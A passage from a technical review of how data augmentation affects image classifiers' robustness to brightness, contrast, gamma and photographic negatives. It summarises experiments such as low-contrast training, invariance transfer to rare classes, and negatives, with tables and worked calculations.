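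Later schemes keep the decreasing curves. *Generalizable Cross-modality Medical Image Segmentation via Style Augmentation and Dual Normalization* (2021) uses three increasing functions, which it treats as producing images similar to the originals, and three decreasing ones, which it treats as producing dissimilar images. *FIESTA* (2024) applies a separate curve to each labelled region of a scan and inverts each curve with a set probability. The brighter of two regions can then become the darker one even if neither curve is inverted.

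*Source Identification* (2023) calls its curve monotonic but draws all four heights independently between 0 and 1. With heights of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5, for example, the standard Bézier formula maps 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 to 0.5, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.5, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. On average, the four heights are in ascending order in only one of 24 draws. Calling a scheme "monotonic" is therefore weak evidence about what its network trained on, and a benefit from schemes like these could come from the order-reversing curves.

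### Training on low contrast

The clearest experiment on a strictly increasing change is by Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*. They trained five ImageNet-trained networks for five more passes through the data. They set each image's contrast to a random level c between 1 and 100 percent, using the formula from their 2018 study, cx + (1 − c)/2. The table shows the percentage of validation images each network labelled correctly before and after this extra training.

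| Network | 100% contrast | 15% contrast | 5% contrast | 1% contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 77 → 77 | 74 → 77 | 49 → 75 | 0 → 60 |
| ResNet-50 | 74 → 74 | 40 → 74 | 7 → 71 | 0 → 52 |
| VGG-16 | 70 → 71 | 53 → 70 | 15 → 65 | 1 → 50 |
| NASNetMobile | 73 → 73 | 66 → 71 | 27 → 70 | 0 → 45 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71 → 71 | 38 → 69 | 5 → 66 | 0 → 40 |

Accuracy at full contrast didn't fall, and the networks that had been worst at low contrast nearly caught up with the best. Most of the improvement came in the first pass through the data. Weights changed by an average of only about 1 percent of their typical size, with the largest changes in the first few layers.

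The two researchers also trained Inception-V3, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 from random weights under identical conditions. The versions trained with random contrast kept their full accuracy down to 5 percent contrast and about half at 1 percent. Without random contrast, the three designs performed similarly, and the training algorithm mattered more than the design. This comparison also tested their 2018 hypothesis that networks are more robust if they have several convolutional layers before the first max-pooling layer. Versions with more such layers did slightly better, so the hypothesis may be right, but it explains little of the large differences between the networks that other researchers had trained.

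Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner conclude that contrast augmentation is enough to make a network invariant to contrast. Their results support a narrower claim, because accuracy fell sharply at 1 percent contrast even though the training range included that level. Training contrasts were drawn uniformly from 1 to 100 percent, so only about 4 percent were below 5 percent and the networks rarely trained on the hardest images. Drawing the logarithm of the contrast uniformly would have made those images far more common. If the software rounded the images to 8 bits, some of the loss at 1 percent was also unavoidable, because only three or four levels per channel remained.

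The training also covered only one kind of gain and offset, which shrinks pixels towards mid-grey. None of the low-contrast training images resembled a dark, low-contrast picture, whose pixels shrink towards black. Tests with gamma changes suggest that this matters. The extra training improved accuracy by up to about 20 percent for exponents below 1, but for exponents above 1 it did not help consistently and sometimes lowered accuracy by about 2 percent. An exponent of 0.3 moves the four example pixels to between 0.38 and 0.88, roughly as reducing contrast towards grey does. An exponent of 3 moves them to between 0 and 0.26, where the low-contrast training images had no pixels.

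### Stable accuracy and changing activations

Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner measured accuracy, so they showed robustness and not invariance. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann, in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, looked at the activations themselves. They trained a network with nine convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 with random changes in brightness, contrast, position and shape. For each layer, they then calculated

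1 − (difference in activations between an image and its altered copy) / (average difference between that image and other images).

A score of 1 means the change has no effect on the layer. Despite the augmentation, no layer was more invariant than the raw pixels. The network had learned to give altered images the right label without learning to represent them the same way as the originals.

Hernández-García and colleagues then added a penalty like the one in step 4, but on the activations of every layer. They put several altered copies of each image in the same batch and penalised differences among the copies, relative to differences among all the images in the batch. Invariance now rose with each layer except the last. Accuracy was 92.2 percent, compared with 91.5 without the penalty, and training took about 10 percent longer.

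The experiment doesn't show how much of this applies to brightness and contrast, because it altered them together with position and shape. Moving an object changes which units respond to it, so the spatial changes may account for most of the low scores. The result is still a good reason not to infer invariance from accuracy. The small difference in accuracy also suggests that a classifier on this dataset gains little from more invariant internal representations.

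### Twenty-four kinds of change

In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang compared augmentation across 24 kinds of image change in five groups: geometric, noise, blur, weather and photometric. The only two photometric changes are to gamma and brightness. Their worst-case test tries 50 random settings of each change on each image, and a single error counts as a failure. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without augmentation labelled 68.4 percent of unaltered images correctly, but passed this test on only 21.4 percent, averaged over the 24 changes.

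Training against the worst of several settings takes a lot of computation, since the network must process each of them. Sehwag and colleagues found that, on a ten-class version of ImageNet, training on a single random setting gave similar accuracy to training on the worst of ten, with about a sixth of the computation. This result is plausible for changes with only one or two parameters, because random draws soon cover the whole range.

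Training on gamma changes also improved accuracy under brightness changes, and vice versa. On ImageNet, training on one of these two photometric changes raised worst-case accuracy on the other by an average of 20 points. Training on the tested change itself raised it by 26.8 points, so about three-quarters of the benefit carried over. In the other four groups, only 6 to 10 points carried over. On the ten-class version, photometric accuracy rose by 56 points with training on the other change and 61 with training on the tested one. The photometric average may overstate how well photometric training generalises, because it covers only two closely related changes, while the geometric group has eight. On ImageNet, training on the other groups lowered photometric accuracy by 2 to 6 points. On the ten-class version, geometric training raised it by 7 points, while training on noise, blur or weather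 changed it by at most 2 points.

The starting accuracy for the photometric group on ImageNet was probably 33.7 percent. The paper's text gives 18.6 percent for ImageNet and 33.7 percent for the ten-class version, but the two sets of group averages seem to be swapped. The averages given for the ten-class version, weighted by the number of changes in each group, come to 21.4 percent, which is the overall figure for ImageNet.

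One network can learn all 24 changes at once. Sehwag and colleagues picked a random change for each image at every training step, which raised average worst-case accuracy from 21.4 to 50.0 percent and accuracy on unaltered images from 68.4 to 71.8 percent. The photometric group improved by 22.1 points, nearly as much as with training on a single photometric change. The comparison network was trained without any augmentation, even the usual flips and crops, so part of the 3.4-point improvement on unaltered images probably comes from simply having some augmentation.

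### Learning the change from examples

Formulas for gain and gamma are only approximations of how real lighting changes a picture. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) proposes learning the change instead. A second network, G, trains on two collections of unlabelled photographs, such as dark and bright pictures of house numbers, which need not show the same houses. It learns to turn an image x from the first collection into one that would fit in the second, and a random code δ sets the details. The classifier's weights w then minimise the average over the training images of

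max over δ of (error on G(x, δ)).

The paper tries three ways of choosing δ: several random codes, the most damaging of several random codes, and a search that follows derivatives. The next table shows percentage accuracy on the second collection. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB German traffic signs. In each case, the labelled training images have low brightness or contrast and the test images have high brightness or contrast.

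| Shift | Ordinary training | Random codes | Worst of several random codes | Derivative search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, brightness | 30.5 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| SVHN, contrast | 55.9 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| GTSRB, brightness | 40.3 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| GTSRB, contrast | 44.5 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 55.1 |

On SVHN contrast, the random methods gained about 18 points, while the derivative search gained nothing. On GTSRB brightness, the random methods gained 8 and 10 points and the derivative search gained 24.5. No method was best in every case, but random codes always helped. As in the study by Sehwag and colleagues, choosing the worst of several random settings made little difference compared with using random ones.

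G had access to unlabelled images from the collection that supplied the test conditions, so the method can be used only when such images exist. The comparison also omits training on random gains and offsets, a simpler method that might have produced much of the same improvement without a second network. Finally, G does not have to preserve the order of the pixel values, so the experiment tests robustness to realistic lighting changes more than to monotonic transformations.

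### The range of the training changes

Training a network on gains from 0.7 to 1.3 doesn't necessarily make it robust to a gain of 0.2. Similarly, in the contrast experiment, training on greyish images didn't help with images darkened by a high gamma exponent. A wider range covers more conditions, but it also produces more images in which clipping and rounding have made the object unrecognisable. If those images keep their original labels, the network learns from examples that contain no usable evidence for their labels.

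Augmentation is also harmful when brightness determines the right answer. For example, brightening a circle in Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy's grey-circle task can move it into another class, which would make the original label wrong for the brightened copy. The values in some medical scans also have a physical meaning. *Feature Dropout* (2022) gives everyday examples, such as identifying bird species by colour and telling the time of day by brightness.

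### What colour jitter removes

The loss is easiest to measure in self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels. In a common version, the network learns to give the same internal representation to two randomly altered copies of each photograph. The copies usually share the same colours, so the network could match them by colour alone. Colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, hue and saturation, prevents this and forces the network to use shapes.

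In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) measured how much this reduces accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 in this way on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with different kinds of colour augmentation. They then kept its weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on its representations, either for CIFAR-100 or for Flowers-102, which has 102 kinds of flower. All images were 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

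| Colour augmentation | CIFAR-100 | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 36.5 |
| Brightness and contrast | 31.8 | 42.0 |
| Brightness, contrast, hue and saturation | 42.0 | 37.0 |
| The same, plus random conversion to greyscale (the default) | 59.9 | 30.0 |
| Brightness, contrast and realistic lamp colours | 47.3 | 42.8 |

The default jitter gave the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the lowest on flowers. Changing only brightness and contrast raised flower accuracy by 5.5 points, so the harm came from the changes to colour, above all the conversion to greyscale, which lowered accuracy by another 7 points. On CIFAR-100, changing only brightness and contrast lowered accuracy by ten points, and it isn't clear why.

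The last row is the researchers' own method. It multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate factors, as a real change of illumination does, to imitate lamps and daylight with colour temperatures from 3,000 to 15,000 kelvin. The colours don't shift so far that a yellow flower turns blue.

In a larger experiment, the default jitter no longer lowered accuracy on flowers. The default scored 93.2 percent on Flowers-102 and the lamp colours 90.3 percent, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and images of 224 by 224 pixels. Zini and colleagues suggest that colour matters less at this size because shape and texture are informative enough. But the training data and the network also changed, so image size may not be the whole explanation. On T1K+, a collection of textures, the default still did worse, scoring 71.4 percent against 77.4 percent for the lamp colours.

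Joining the representations of the two networks gave the best result on all five datasets in the larger experiment. On T1K+, the pair reached 80.5 percent, while two networks that both used the default jitter reached 73.5 percent together, so having two networks doesn't fully explain the benefit. With one representation that depends on colour and another that mostly doesn't, researchers don't have to decide in advance which information a later task will need.

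*Feature Dropout* concludes more generally that the benefit of hue shifts and greyscaling comes at least partly from something other than invariance to colour, such as preventing the network from relying on a single easy clue. If invariance were the purpose, researchers could get it exactly by converting every image to greyscale. They don't, because many tasks need colour.

### Whether large training sets make augmentation unnecessary

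A model trained on billions of web images has already processed many dark, faded and overexposed ones, so adding artificial brightness changes to its training data may help little. Darkening had only a small effect on the vision-language models that Saxena and colleagues tested, which is consistent with this idea, but the models' developers may also have used augmentation. One could test the idea directly by training the same network on increasingly large collections, with and without random gain and gamma changes, and checking whether the benefit of augmentation shrinks to zero.

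The answer probably depends on the field. Medical collections are much smaller than the web, and a few scanners may supply most of the images. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) still applies random gains, offsets and contrast changes to chest X-rays. For raw camera data, *RAWild* has a network predict a tone curve for each image. The curve is strongly bent for a sensor with a wide range of brightness and nearly straight for one with a narrow range. Both papers deal with images that are much rarer on the web than ordinary photographs, though their choices don't prove that explicit treatment of brightness is necessary.

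## Whether learned invariance transfers to unseen classes and other distortions

Augmentation can apply a gain or gamma change to every training image, so it treats all classes alike. Lighting in the original photographs varies less evenly across classes. A collection may contain thousands of pictures of dogs in every kind of light but only five of a rare bird, all taken at noon. Darkness changes pictures of dogs and birds in much the same way, so a network could in principle learn from the dogs to ignore it in the birds. In experiments, networks did this only partly, and under some conditions they instead used the change as a clue to the class.

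### Small classes in an uneven training set

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this with Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They removed images until the k-th largest class had about 1/k² as many as the largest. Of the 7,864 images left, 4,828 belonged to the largest class and 5 to the smallest. By this rule, the five largest classes held about 90 percent of the images, and around 20 classes had only five each. They built 30 such training sets, each with the classes in a different random order, so the results don't depend on which characters were rare.

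They then altered every image once, rotating the characters in one version of the data, replacing the black background with a random dark grey in another, and thickening or thinning the strokes in a third. Each image kept the same grey throughout training, so a class of five images had only five background greys, whereas augmentation would have drawn a new grey every time an image came up.

To measure invariance, Zhou and colleagues used the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence,

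eKLD = average over x and x′ of Σⱼ P(j|x) log(P(j|x) / P(j|x′)),

where x is an image, x′ is a randomly altered copy of it, and P(j|x) is the network's probability for class j. The value is 0 if the probabilities never change. Take the earlier network that gave a dog photograph 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", and its darkened copy 0.6 and 0.4. The sum is 0.9 log 1.5 + 0.1 log 0.25, or about 0.23, although both answers are right.

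On new test images, eKLD was higher for smaller classes under all three kinds of change, so the networks were least invariant on the rarest characters. A ResNet-20 and a plain convolutional network showed the same pattern.

A standard remedy for uneven class sizes is to draw images from the small classes more often. Zhou and colleagues trained normally for 30 passes through the data and then drew all classes equally often for 20 more. This generally lowered eKLD, but the small classes still had the highest values, probably because resampling repeats the same five images and adds no new backgrounds. Tang et al., in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, similarly found that most methods that only correct for class size did worse on their benchmarks, in which the variation within each class is also uneven.

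Small classes have both fewer original characters and fewer backgrounds than large ones. To separate these two differences, Zhou and colleagues started every class with five originals and made the larger classes by altering those five repeatedly. The pattern was the same, so the variety of alterations matters even when the number of originals is equal.

Part of the pattern may still come from the measure, eKLD. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 6 in raw score. If an altered background cuts the lead to 5, the correct class's probability falls from 0.998 to 0.993 and the divergence is about 0.002. If the lead instead falls from 1 to 0, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.50 and the divergence is about 0.11, roughly sixty times as large for the same change in score. Networks are usually less confident about classes with few examples, so eKLD would probably be higher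 for those classes even if the scores moved equally.

### Whether the background change keeps the order

The new background value was between 0 and 100, on a scale where white is 255. For a character with pure white strokes, replacing the black background with a grey of value v is a monotonic transformation that multiplies each pixel value, scaled to between 0 and 1, by 1 − v/255 and then adds v/255.

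Real strokes also have grey edges. If the software replaces only the black pixels, as the paper's description implies, an edge pixel with a value of 60 is brighter than the original background but darker than a new background of 80. The change is then not strictly monotonic, but only a thin band of pixels around each stroke swaps order with the background, so the experiment is still reasonable evidence about gain and offset.

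Zhou and colleagues normalised all images with the mean and standard deviation of the whole training set. If they had standardised each image separately, every background version of a purely two-tone character would have become identical, and the networks would have had almost nothing to learn about backgrounds in the small classes.

### Learning the change from the large classes

The researchers' own remedy, generative invariance transfer, uses a second network to learn the variation:

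1. Train an image-to-image network on the whole dataset, without class labels, to produce varied versions of any image it receives.
2. While training the classifier, replace about half of each batch with such versions and keep the original labels.
3. Optionally, do this only for classes below a chosen size.

The second network never receives a label, so what it learns from the large classes can carry over to the small ones. Zhou and colleagues compared it with the ideal case of augmenting with the true transformation. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) in percent. All rows include resampling. LDAM is a training objective designed for classes of uneven size.

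| Training | Background intensity | Stroke thickness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | 42.2 | 39.5 |
| With generated versions | 50.0 | 49.2 |
| With the true transformation | 44.2 | 53.6 |
| LDAM objective | 54.1 | 50.4 |
| With generated versions | 58.9 | 56.8 |
| With the true transformation | 54.5 | 60.4 |

The generated versions made invariance more even across class sizes and raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points. The true brightness transformation, which supplies unlimited random backgrounds, raised accuracy by only 2.0 points with the ordinary objective and 0.4 with LDAM, and the 95 percent intervals extend more than a point on either side. So the missing invariance to background intensity, though clear in eKLD, reduced accuracy very little. For stroke thickness, the corresponding gains from the true transformation were 14 and 10 points.

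Most of the benefit of the generated backgrounds must therefore have come from something other than the backgrounds themselves. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the second network also learned natural variation in the handwriting.

They also tried the method on real photographs. On a class-imbalanced version of the German traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, whose lighting varies widely, training with generated variants raised balanced accuracy from 77.3 to 81.4 percent with LDAM and from 64.5 to 75.2 percent with the ordinary objective. The generated signs varied in lighting, colour and background together, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from lighting. The method brought no improvement on iNaturalist, which has 8,142 species. The researchers suspect that keeping so many species recognisable would require a stronger generator.

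Generated images also have lower quality than the originals, so the generative method can harm large classes. RandAugment, a ready-made set of random image changes, did better than this method on a class-imbalanced CIFAR-100 with the ordinary objective (45.5 against 42.7 percent), though slightly worse with LDAM (43.4 against 44.4). Gain, offset and gamma have known formulas, so augmenting every class directly is simpler than training a generator, which makes sense only for changes that nobody can write as a formula.

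### Negatives of nine classes out of ten

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found much stronger transfer between classes, but for an order-reversing transformation. They trained a small network with six convolutional layers on all the ordinary images in a dataset, plus the photographic negatives of nine of its ten classes, then tested it on negatives of the held-out class. The table shows the percentage accuracy, averaged over all ten choices of held-out class.

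| Dataset | Batch normalisation | Trained on ordinary images only | Trained with negatives of nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 38.7 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 21.4 | 15.6 |
| MNIST | Yes | 28.3 | 97.7 |
| MNIST | No | 12.2 | 0 |

With batch normalisation, the networks recognised most negatives of a class they had trained on only in its ordinary form. Without batch normalisation, the extra negatives lowered accuracy. Weight penalties and dropout, two common ways to prevent overfitting, did not change this.

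The two accuracy columns aren't strictly comparable, because the left one comes from negatives of test images and the right one from negatives of training images. This hardly matters for MNIST, where a network trained on ordinary digits alone scored 28.3 percent on negatives of the test digits and 29.1 percent on negatives of the training digits. It may matter more for CIFAR-10, since the networks labelled every ordinary training image correctly but only about 80 percent of the test images. Some of the increase from 38.7 to 75.8 percent could be because the networks had trained on the ordinary versions of the same images.

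An accuracy of 0 is worse than the 10 percent expected from guessing, but it can result from the design of the experiment. The negatives in the training data come from only nine of the ten classes. If the missing class is the digit 9, a network can fit the training data perfectly while following the rule that an image with a white background is never a 9, and it will then get every negative 9 wrong.

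The same thing happened when the negatives came from another dataset, notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in many typefaces. Hosseini and colleagues trained one network to label both letters and digits, and included negatives of the letters but not the digits. With 10 to 100 negative letters, accuracy on negative digits fell from 28.3 percent to 0, presumably because the network had come to associate a white background with letters. Accuracy rose to 99 percent with 10,000 negative letters and 99.8 percent with the full set.

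Increasing the variety of negatives helped, as did increasing their number. With the number fixed at 10,000, drawing them from eight digits instead of four improved accuracy on negatives of the other digits. Negatives of random noise did not help with digits, where accuracy stayed at about 30 percent.

The learned robustness also persisted through further training. A network trained first on letters and their negatives, and then only on ordinary digits, labelled 95.4 percent of negative digits correctly. This is encouraging for anyone who fine-tunes a pretrained model on a small dataset with little variation, although digits and letters are far more alike than most pairs of datasets.

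### When the change becomes a clue to the class

In another of their 2018 experiments, Hosseini and colleagues gave each negative image the label of the next class, so a negative car counted as a bird. The CIFAR-10 network trained on these labels reached 75.4 percent accuracy on ordinary test images and 75.7 percent on relabelled negatives, compared with 78.3 and 78.5 percent for a network trained on correctly labelled negatives. Convolutional networks can therefore learn either to ignore the direction of contrast or to depend on it, with similar accuracy on ordinary images.

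Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, varied how many classes appeared in altered form. They trained a version of AlexNet on FaceScrub, which has over 50,000 photographs of 388 people, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They altered half the training images at random for a chosen set of people or objects, and left all images of the other classes unaltered.

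When the training set included altered images of only a few people, the network identified those people in altered images with close to 100 percent accuracy, higher than when the training set included altered images of everyone. The network was using a shortcut rather than recognizing faces despite the alterations. It had learned to treat an alteration such as blur as a feature of those people's faces, so it mostly assigned altered images of other people to them too.

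As more classes appeared altered, the shortcut stopped working. Accuracy on altered images of the remaining classes rose, and accuracy on the altered classes fell somewhat. Zaidi and colleagues also measured how far the change affected single active neurons, with

1 − |a′ − a| / (a′ + a),

where a is a neuron's activation for the original image and a′ its activation for the altered one. A neuron that goes from 0.8 to 0.6 scores about 0.86. In the layer before the output, this score rose along with accuracy on classes that the network had never trained on in altered form. Accuracy on the altered classes themselves did not require it. High accuracy on brightened training classes is therefore weak evidence of invariance, and a test on a held-out class is a better one.

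Transfer depended on the kind of change. A few altered classes were enough for greyscale conversion and hue reversal, probably because the photographs already varied in lighting and colour. Blur, edge filters and contrast inversion required more classes, and rotations by 90 and 180 degrees barely transferred. The twelve changes did not include a simple change of brightness, contrast or gamma, but the colour results suggest that these would be among the easier ones, since ordinary photographs also vary in all three.

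### Why the experiments disagree

None of these studies varied all the relevant conditions in a single experiment, so the following explanation of their differing results is an inference. The most obvious difference is how many classes supply the variation. In the nine-of-ten experiment, negatives came in equal numbers from 90 percent of the classes. In the Kuzushiji data, every class had some variation, but five of the 49 classes supplied most of it. Zaidi and colleagues found that invariance in their networks grew with the number of altered classes, which suggests that such a concentration would limit transfer.

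The networks also differed in how well they had learned the class being tested. The tenth class in CIFAR-10 had about 4,000 ordinary training images and lacked only negatives, while a rare Kuzushiji character had five images in total. A network that hardly recognises a character can't be expected to recognise it consistently on different backgrounds.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies also measured different things. Hosseini and colleagues counted correct labels, while Zhou and colleagues measured shifts in probability. If unlimited backgrounds raise accuracy by at most 2 points, the networks had already transferred most of the robustness to background intensity that they needed to label images correctly, even though their output probabilities still changed with it.

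Normalisation is harder to place. Since batch normalisation is only a linear step after training, the networks without it could have represented the same solution. It must have changed which solution training found. For a filter with weights w and bias c, the output on a negative is

w·(1 − x) + c = sum(w) − w·x + c.

A filter with weights w and bias c outputs c over the black background of a digit and sum(w) + c over the white background of its negative. Without normalisation, later layers can easily use this large difference as a clue. Batch normalisation rescales it during training, when each batch contains both kinds of image, and so may make the shapes of the digits relatively easier to use. Alternatively, if the test software computed its normalisation statistics from batches containing only negatives, it would have re-centred them, and the benefit would come from the test procedure.

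Batch normalisation isn't enough by itself, because Zhou and colleagues' plain network had batch normalisation in every block and still transferred poorly to small classes. It doesn't seem to be necessary either, because Zaidi and colleagues' AlexNet used an older kind of normalisation, which compares neighbouring filters, and its robustness still transferred. But they standardised their images first. If the software did this for each image separately, a negative's standardised values are the original's with the signs flipped, so its average is still zero and the white background is a less obvious clue.

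A decisive experiment would independently vary the number of altered classes, the number of images per class and the normalisation. It would use gain and gamma changes instead of negatives, and report accuracy and eKLD.

### From one distortion to another

A network may also encounter a kind of change that was absent from all its training classes. Geirhos and colleagues, who compared people with pretrained networks at low contrast, also trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights, each on one kind of distortion at several strengths. They used the same 16 categories, so guessing gives about 6 percent accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of these networks and for people.

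| Training images | Colour | Greyscale | 5% contrast | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96.7 | 87.8 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| Greyscale | 90.6 | 95.6 | 14.2 | 7.3 |
| Greyscale, contrast from 1 to 100% | 50.0 | 94.1 | 89.4 | 6.9 |
| Uniform noise | 8.1 | 9.8 | 29.0 | 80.3 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10.4 | 10.3 | 28.6 | 10.2 |
| (People) | 88.5 | 86.6 | 47.6 | 45.6 |

Training on reduced contrast raised accuracy at 5 percent contrast from 14.2 to 89.4 percent, far above the human score, and lowered accuracy on ordinary greyscale pictures by only 1.5 points. It hardly helped with uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. On blurred, high-pass filtered, phase-scrambled and rotated pictures, the contrast-trained network scored within about 5 points of the network trained on ordinary greyscale pictures,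 sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

Training on other distortions didn't substitute for training on contrast. No network trained on only one other distortion exceeded 40 percent accuracy at 5 percent contrast.

The strangest results came from the network trained on uniform noise, which correctly classified only 9.8 percent of clean greyscale photographs at full contrast, barely better than guessing, but 29.0 percent at 5 percent contrast. Its training images included some clean photographs at 30 percent contrast, because Geirhos and colleagues reduced the pictures to greyscale and 30 percent contrast before adding noise, and the range of noise strengths included zero. Raising the contrast from 30 to 100 percent is a strictly increasing change that loses no detail and makes the pictures clearer to a person. The network nevertheless stopped recognising them, possibly because it had learned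 to treat large differences between neighbouring pixels as noise.

The contrast-trained network had a similar problem with colour. It scored 50.0 percent on colour photographs, while a network trained on unaltered greyscale photographs scored 90.6 percent. Seven of the eight contrast levels used to train the first network were at or below 50 percent, so it may have become very sensitive to small differences in pixel values, including those between the red, green and blue channels, which its greyscale training images never contained. Engineers who add contrast augmentation should therefore apply it to colour images if the network will later receive them.

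Mixing two kinds of training image helped more. A network trained half on ordinary colour photographs and half on images with uniform noise reached 97.9 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs and 46.3 percent at 5 percent contrast, where a network trained on colour photographs alone reached 13.1 percent. This gain isn't evidence that learning about noise transfers to contrast, because the noisy images were themselves at 30 percent contrast and the mixed networks trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100.

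Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks handle the distortions they trained on and little else. A network trained on eight of the distortions scored only 11 to 14 percent on the kind of noise left out, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70 percent. Brightness and gamma seem to be an exception. Sehwag and colleagues found that training on either one improved performance on the other about three-quarters as much as training on the other directly. Both are smooth increasing curves, and many settings of one closely resemble settings of the other. Transfer seems to depend on how similar the altered images are, rather than on whether a person would group the two distortions together.

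### Photographic negatives

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues trained networks only on ordinary images and tested them on negatives (*On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, 2017). They also asked ten people to match traffic signs to reference pictures of the 43 classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Images | Classifier | Originals | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
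| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 99.2 | 34.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-layer network | 78.2 | 38.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9-layer network | 84.0 | 47.9 |
| GTSRB, colour | 8-layer network | 98.5 | 12.7 |
| GTSRB, greyscale | 8-layer network | 98.1 | 12.3 |
| GTSRB, colour | People | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| GTSRB, greyscale | People | 98.0 | 96.4 |

The network and the human participants were almost equally accurate on ordinary signs. On negatives, the network's accuracy fell by 86 percentage points and the participants' by about one. The participants didn't know that some pictures would be negatives. But they could compare shapes with the reference pictures, which is easier than naming a sign from memory.

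The greyscale result rules out strange colours as the main cause, since the network did just as badly without colour. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of variety in the training images. CIFAR-10 contains both light and dark birds, so a network can't depend much on which side of an edge is brighter, whereas signs of one type all look much the same. This explanation fits the results on the three datasets, but the datasets also differ in difficulty and number of classes.

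A linear classifier shows why a negative can be so harmful. If its score for a class is s = w·x + c, its score for the negative is

w·(1 − x) + c = sum(w) + 2c − s.

Each class's score is now a constant minus its original score. If the constants are similar for all classes, the correct class goes from the highest score to the lowest. In their 2018 experiments, Hosseini and colleagues measured exactly 0 percent accuracy for such a classifier on negative MNIST digits.

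Training on negatives can't teach a linear classifier to recognize both images and their negatives. With two classes, let m be class A's score minus class B's score on an image. On the negative, this difference is K − m, where K is the same for all images. Classifying an A and its negative correctly requires m > 0 and K − m > 0, so K must be positive. Classifying a B and its negative correctly requires K to be negative, so no linear classifier can get both pairs right. When Hosseini and colleagues trained one on digits and their negatives, it labelled only about 15 percent of its training images correctly. Networks with ReLU layers don't have this limit, and the convolutional network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by just 1.4 points when it also trained on negatives.

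Other kinds of augmentation may even reduce robustness to reversed contrast. In the 2017 study, adding shifted and mirrored digits to the MNIST training data left accuracy on ordinary digits unchanged but lowered accuracy on negatives from 34.7 to 12.4 percent. Hosseini and colleagues repeated this several times with similar results. They interpret the drop as a sign that the network fit the training distribution more closely, including its dark backgrounds.

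These networks were small and trained on one or two narrow datasets. The vision-language models that Saxena and colleagues tested in 2026 lost 10.1 points on negatives, about 22 percent of what the image adds to their MMBench scores. By a comparable calculation, with guessing as the baseline, the traffic-sign network lost about 91 percent of its advantage on negatives and the nine-layer CIFAR-10 network lost 49 percent. The newer models plausibly do better because their training collections are larger and more varied, and may well include some negatives. But multiple-choice questions about a whole scene are also easier than telling 43 signs apart, so we can't tell from this comparison how well the newer models would read a negative traffic sign.

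## Evidence from real cameras and medical scanners

Software can apply the same increasing curve to every pixel, but nightfall or a new scanner setting usually changes an image in more complicated ways. Whether ranking, standardising or augmentation helps depends on whether the real change preserves the order of pixel values and whether the network needs their absolute values.

| Change | Does it keep the order of values? | Does the absolute value carry meaning? |
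|---|---|---|
| Longer camera exposure | Yes, until pixels clip | Rarely |
| Day to night | No | Rarely |
| MRI, same sequence on another scanner | Roughly | No |
| MRI, different sequence | Often not | No |
| CT, contrast agent in the blood | No, some tissues brighten more than others | Yes, but it depends on timing |
| Radiograph, different display window | Yes, apart from clipping | Not on any fixed scale |

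### What exposure, tone mapping and darkness do

A longer exposure multiplies every pixel value by the same factor until the brightest pixels reach the sensor's maximum. The camera then applies tone mapping, which fits the sensor's wide range of values into the 256 levels of an ordinary file. Using a single curve for the whole picture keeps the pixel values in order, though different values can become equal. But some cameras brighten the shadows separately, which can change the order. For example, if a shaded face has a value of 0.1 and a sunlit wall 0.3, multiplying the shaded region by 4 and leaving the wall unchanged raises the face to 0.4, making it brighter than the wall.

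Low light makes images noisier, because light arrives as separate photons at random times. A pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N from one picture to the next. By day, two patches might average 10,000 and 12,000 photons, and chance variation of about 100 photons will practically never reverse their order. With a thousandth of the light, they average 10 and 12, and the brighter patch records fewer photons than the darker one about 30 percent of the time. Neither ranking the pixels nor taking logarithms of the raw sensor values can undo these swaps, although logarithms handle the change of exposure well.

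At night, light also comes from different sources. The sky is usually brighter than the road by day, but at night headlamps light the road under a black sky, and windows that looked dark against a wall may be the brightest things in the picture. No increasing curve can reproduce this reversal, because it would have to map the sky to a lower value than the road.

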